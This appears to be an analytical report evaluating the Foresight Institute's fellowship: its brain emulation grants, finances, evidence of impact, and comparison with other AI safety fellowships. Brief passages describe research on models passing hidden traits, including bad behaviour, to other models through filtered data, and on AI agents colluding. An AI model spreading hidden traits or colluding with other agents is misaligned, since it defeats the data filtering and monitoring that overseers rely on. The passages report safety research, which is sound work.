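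A more basic objection is that the work will come too late. In a 2023 Foresight seminar, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording said that simulating the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, would take a list of the parts and a description of what each neuron does. Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm since the 1980s, so the description is the harder requirement.

One of the July 2025 grants addresses this problem. Philip Shiu of Eon Systems planned to grow islands of about 25 mammalian neurons, record their activity, and then map their connections and proteins. The goal is to predict what neurons do from their structure alone. If that worked, scientists could scan a preserved brain and calculate how it behaved, without recording every cell while the brain was alive. Foresight favours grants that can reach concrete milestones within one to three years because it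 thinks artificial general intelligence may arrive soon. Shiu's project could reach such a milestone, but an emulation of a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, almost certainly could not be completed in that time.

Neurotechnology might also speed up AI development. Children learn language from far fewer words than a language model needs, and a company that found out how could build more capable systems. Foresight now requires grantees to publish their results, so a company could use those findings without doing the research itself.

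Supporters can reply that AI will do much of the work of mapping and modelling brains, so past progress is a poor guide to how long it will take. Lo-fi models could also be useful well before anyone emulates a whole human brain. They can add that a few more neuroscience findings may not speed up AI much, since companies are making rapid progress with little help from the field. But if neuroscience has little to offer the people who build AI, it is also less likely to make their systems safer. The case for brain-like AI needs findings that improve safety more than capabilities, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will.

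Timing seems to be the bigger problem for full emulation, while for brain-inspired models it seems to be faster AI progress. Foresight's latest call for proposals may reflect the timing problem. It lists whole brain emulation under AI-driven science, which it describes as "the work a good AI transition makes possible". The programme first included emulation as a way to make advanced AI safe, but this wording presents it more as a benefit of having done so.

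### The neurotechnology workshops and fellows

Foresight held its first workshop on whole brain emulation in 2023. Thirty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders reviewed the available technology, sketched paths to a full emulation and looked for ways to get there faster, with a focus on uses in AI safety. By late 2024 Foresight was presenting a plan for a $20 million endowment for emulation research. The October 2025 workshop had room for twice as many people and added brain-computer interfaces as a topic. Foresight announced speakers from universities and from companies such as Google and Science, which develops brain implants. A Foresight-funded report on the state of brain emulation, with Shiu among its five authors, came out that autumn.

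Only some of the neurotechnology fellows do work related to this argument. One is Logan Collins, who worked on emulating insect brains, which are much larger than the worm's nervous system but tiny compared with a mouse's brain. Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey is a borderline case. In 2024 he and colleagues published a method for fitting computer models of neuron growth to data, which could help with emulation but is also ordinary computational neuroscience.

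Others work in medicine. Jake Toth gave a talk on treating mental illness without surgery by using ultrasound, electricity and magnetism to reach specific brain circuits. Akash Kulgod works on detecting disease with dogs. Both projects could help many patients, but neither is an attempt to make AI safer. Counting every neurotechnology fellow as an AI safety researcher because of Foresight's grant categories would give a misleading total.

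### AI risk in other focus areas, and the 2027 cohort

Some fellows outside Secure AI also work on AI risk, so the opposite mistake is possible too. For example, Jasper Götting's employer, SecureBio, built its virology test with the Center for AI Safety. The test covers practical knowledge that is rarely in textbooks, and the lack of this knowledge has helped keep untrained people from making dangerous viruses. The AI models' high scores are therefore worrying, even though the same skill is useful to honest researchers.

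Gustavs Zilgalvis, another fellow, wrote in 2025 about the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, including the race to automate AI research and what it could mean for nuclear deterrence. Foresight currently lists Fin Moorhouse as a fellow but gives no year. Moorhouse is a researcher at Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse*. Moorhouse previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and spoke at Harvard in April 2026 about how to govern frontier AI.

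In early December 2026, four months after applications for the 2027 fellowship closed, the Foresight Institute's programme page still listed the same nine fellows as in June, including Moorhouse, and no 2027 cohort. In 2023, the institute had chosen the next year's fellows by autumn and planned to publish their names the following quarter, so the 2027 names may appear around the turn of the year.

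## What is known of the fellowship's effect and standing

Foresight has chosen fellows for ten years, but it does not appear to have published a survey of them or a study of what alumni went on to do, and no outside evaluation seems to exist. The "Transparency & Impact" section of Foresight's website contains its 2024 tax form, an auditor's report and a feedback form. The tax form and the audit cover finances, and the section includes no results from the feedback form.

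Charity Navigator's *The Foresight Institute* doesn't assess what the institute's programmes achieve either. It covers seven points of governance, such as whether the charity has an audit committee and whether it lends money to its officers. Foresight passes six and fails one because it hadn't put its tax form online, which it has since done.

### Success stories and testimonials

Foresight publishes counts of its activities. In its *Q1 2023 Patron Report* (2023), for example, it promised donors five workshops a year, three prizes and more than ten fellows in each field. Its newsletters and annual reports also list fellows' successes, such as papers, grants and new companies. Most of these are easy to verify, but Foresight chooses which ones to report, so a reader can't tell how many fellows had an uneventful year.

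Fellows' own accounts are scarcer. In late 2023 the Foresight Institute quoted three anonymous fellows in a fundraising post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. One praised the chance to meet "brilliant minds", and another had joined partly for the network. Only the third described a result, saying that "the network and prestige has helped with fundraising and partnership development". That fellow gave no amount, named no partner, and may not have worked on AI. Foresight chose the quotations to attract donations, so it would have left out less enthusiastic fellows.

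Foresight's own contribution is visible in a few cases. It became a partner in the Lander Challenge, a competition run by the 2023 fellow Patrick Finley in which young people build rockets that land themselves. Logan Collins's team won $10,000 at a Foresight workshop. Neither project is about AI safety, and the workshop was also open to people who weren't fellows.

According to the LessWrong post, Foresight accepted 30% of applicants for 2023. Its count from October 2022 had suggested a rate of about half, so many people must have applied after that. For 2024, Foresight expected to accept 9%.

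### What the fellowship costs

The institute's spending has grown faster than its fellowship. In 2017, when it had ten fellows, Foresight spent $453,107, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax data. In 2024, with 43 fellows, it spent $3.75 million and took in $9.36 million.

The difference of $5.6 million was mostly not spare money. Donors gave about $4.5 million in cryptocurrency for AI safety and an endowment, according to Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026). At the end of the year Foresight held these sums that it could spend only on a particular purpose:

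| Purpose | Amount held |
|---|---|
| Endowment for whole brain emulation | $2,027,648 |
| AI safety | $1,424,369 |
| Feynman Prizes | $421,984 |
| Fellowship | $340,865 |

Foresight's spending on fellows is much harder to work out. In its 2023 tax filing, as reproduced in Impala's *The Foresight Institute*, it reported about $22,300 under "Fellowships and Prizes" and $2.3 million under its technology programmes. Split among at least 60 fellows, the $22,300 comes to less than $400 each, even before subtracting the prizes.

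The $22,300 reported for 2023 almost certainly leaves out most of the cost. Foresight reported $73,995 on the same line for 2022. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, another copy of its tax data, shows that Foresight paid exactly that amount in grants to individuals in the United States, so salaries, travel and events must have been in the technology total. If Foresight kept its accounts the same way in 2023, the $22,300 was only cash paid to people, and much of it could have been prize money. In that filing, Foresight still described the fellowship as a programme for "ten selected innovators", so it had probably not revised the text for years.

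According to Siviq, Foresight dropped the separate line for 2024 and reported a single total of $3.12 million for all its programmes. That included $62,453 for travel, or about $1,450 per fellow if nobody else travelled. Staff and speakers presumably did travel, but Foresight may also have counted some fellows' flights among its event costs of $548,278. Two trips, two events and a share of the programme manager's salary could come to several thousand dollars per fellow, but this is a guess.

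The $340,865 set aside for the fellowship would come to almost $8,000 per fellow in a cohort of 43. Foresight doesn't explain whether the money is for stipends, travel or several years of running costs. By comparison, its AI safety programme cost $1.52 million in 2024, about 40% of the institute's total spending.

### Would the fellows have succeeded anyway?

Even a complete list of fellows' achievements would not show that the fellowship helped, because Foresight looks for people with a strong record, who tend to do well with or without a fellowship. Roman Yampolskiy, Joscha Bach and Lewis Hammond were all established when Foresight chose them.

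Many fellows also have several backers. Tianyi Alex Qiu has had a grant and a fellowship from Foresight, and fellowships from Anthropic and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Each of these organisations could list Qiu's next paper as its own success, so adding up their lists would count the paper several times. The missing cohort years make it even harder to tell which programme should get credit.

A survey of fellows would provide only limited evidence of the fellowship's effect. MATS, a programme that pairs about 120 aspiring AI safety researchers per cohort with mentors, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the results, warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. It also treats respondents' opinions of how much MATS had helped them as subjective, since they can't know what they would have done without it.

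Foresight could better measure the fellowship's effect by tracking the applicants it almost accepted. It wrote in 2023 that more people deserved a place than it could take, so it should be able to identify rejected applicants who looked about as promising as the fellows. After three years, it could compare how many in each group had found new collaborators, raised money or moved into a new field. With only about seven fellows a year in AI safety and related areas, it would have to combine several cohorts to get meaningful results. In the meantime, it could ask fellows which introductions had led to a paper, grant or job, and check with the person they were introduced to.

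The case for the fellowship is that it can be worth its cost without helping most fellows much. Suppose it costs $5,000 per fellow, and one fellow in 20 meets a collaborator they would not otherwise have met. The programme would break even if that collaboration were worth $100,000, roughly the size of one of Foresight's larger grants. Fellows also give up little, since they keep their jobs.

Contact across fields makes this more plausible. A researcher who studies collusion between AI systems may never meet a cryptographer at an alignment conference, and the cryptographer may not know that the problem exists. Foresight's events regularly bring such people together. But people who aren't fellows can attend too, so the fellowship itself adds only paid travel, personal introductions and perhaps a more reliable invitation.

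Introductions also help most when someone doesn't know anyone in the field, so the fellowship's least established members probably benefit most. A young cryptographer at a university with no AI safety group could gain a lot from three good introductions, while someone who already helps to run a foundation in the field can usually send an email. By asking for a strong record, Foresight probably favours people who need its network less. A mixed cohort still makes sense, because well-connected fellows make the network more useful to everyone else.

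### Programmes that pay for research

Two other fellowships in AI safety give much more direct support. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has had more than 200 people in its Fellows Program since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a research question, usually choosing a project that Anthropic's researchers propose and shaping it with a mentor. They receive a stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing.

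More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship. In one project, fellows studied "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. Bad behaviour could also spread this way, even when the researchers had carefully filtered the data.

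These papers are better evidence than Foresight's success stories because the fellows did the research during Anthropic's programme, with its money and mentors. Talented people might have published something anyway, but probably not the same work. Over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time, so the programme is a good route to a job and Anthropic benefits from running it. Fellows have to work on questions that fit the company's priorities, which someone with an unusual idea of their own may not want to do.

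The Cooperative AI Foundation, where Hammond was research director, supports a narrower field. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 fellows chosen from 240 applicants. They get annual budgets for computing, conferences, productivity and wellbeing. The best applicants, whom the foundation calls Scholars, can also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. Several fellows plan to study collusion, and one will build decoy agents to test whether other AI agents would conspire.

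| | Foresight Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program | Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs | No stipend listed | Stipend | Up to $40,000 a year, Scholars only |
| Research costs | No budget listed | About $15,000 a month for computing | Annual budgets for computing and conferences |
| Research | Fellow's existing work | Project with an Anthropic mentor | Fellow's proposal on cooperative AI |
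| Published results | Selected successes | Over 65% published | None yet for the 2026 cohort |

The Cooperative AI Foundation accepted just under 6% of applicants, about the same share as Foresight, but offers far more money. A low acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to what a fellow will get.

Someone who wants to start AI safety research would usually be better off at Anthropic, which doesn't require a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. The Cooperative AI Foundation suits a doctoral student who already works on interactions between AI agents but can't afford enough computing power. Foresight is most useful to someone who already has funding and wants to meet people from other fields. It also takes people whose work wouldn't qualify for the other two programmes, such as a neuroscientist working on brain emulation. Some people, like Qiu, get into more than one.

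### Standing in AI safety

The fellowship has some recognition in the AI safety community, though there is little public evidence of it. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board listed the *2026 Foresight Fellowship* under AI safety, information security and biosecurity. It listed the next year's fellowship under AI safety and policy, and also named AI governance networking as a benefit.

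This shows that the board's editors consider the fellowship relevant, but it probably doesn't show that they examined it closely. They tagged the 2026 fellowship with nine kinds of skills, from forecasting to politics. They also recommended it for testing one's fit for a career, which is odd because the programme expects applicants to already have a record in their field.

Foresight has clearer standing as a funder. According to Siviq, in 2024 it gave $107,110 to FAR AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, and $70,000 to MATS. The donors who gave Foresight millions for AI safety and brain emulation must have trusted it to spend the money well. But they were supporting its grants and research plans, so their confidence doesn't necessarily extend to the fellowship.

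The same is true of a $485,000 grant listed in Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026). Support from a group that specialises in extreme risks is some evidence of Foresight's standing, but the grant is for expanding Existential Hope and involving more people around the world in developing visions of good futures. It is larger than the total Foresight held for its fellowship at the end of 2024.

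Foresight's post on LessWrong is even weaker evidence. It shows that the institute looks for donors among people who care about AI safety, but not what those people think of the fellowship.

Another sign of standing is whether fellows mention the title when they introduce themselves to others in the field. In a biography for the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2026, Qiu listed Anthropic, research groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Peking University, and two best-paper awards, but not Foresight. Qiu may not yet have been a Foresight fellow, and one biography is weak evidence, but Qiu also left out a grant that Foresight had announced seven months earlier.
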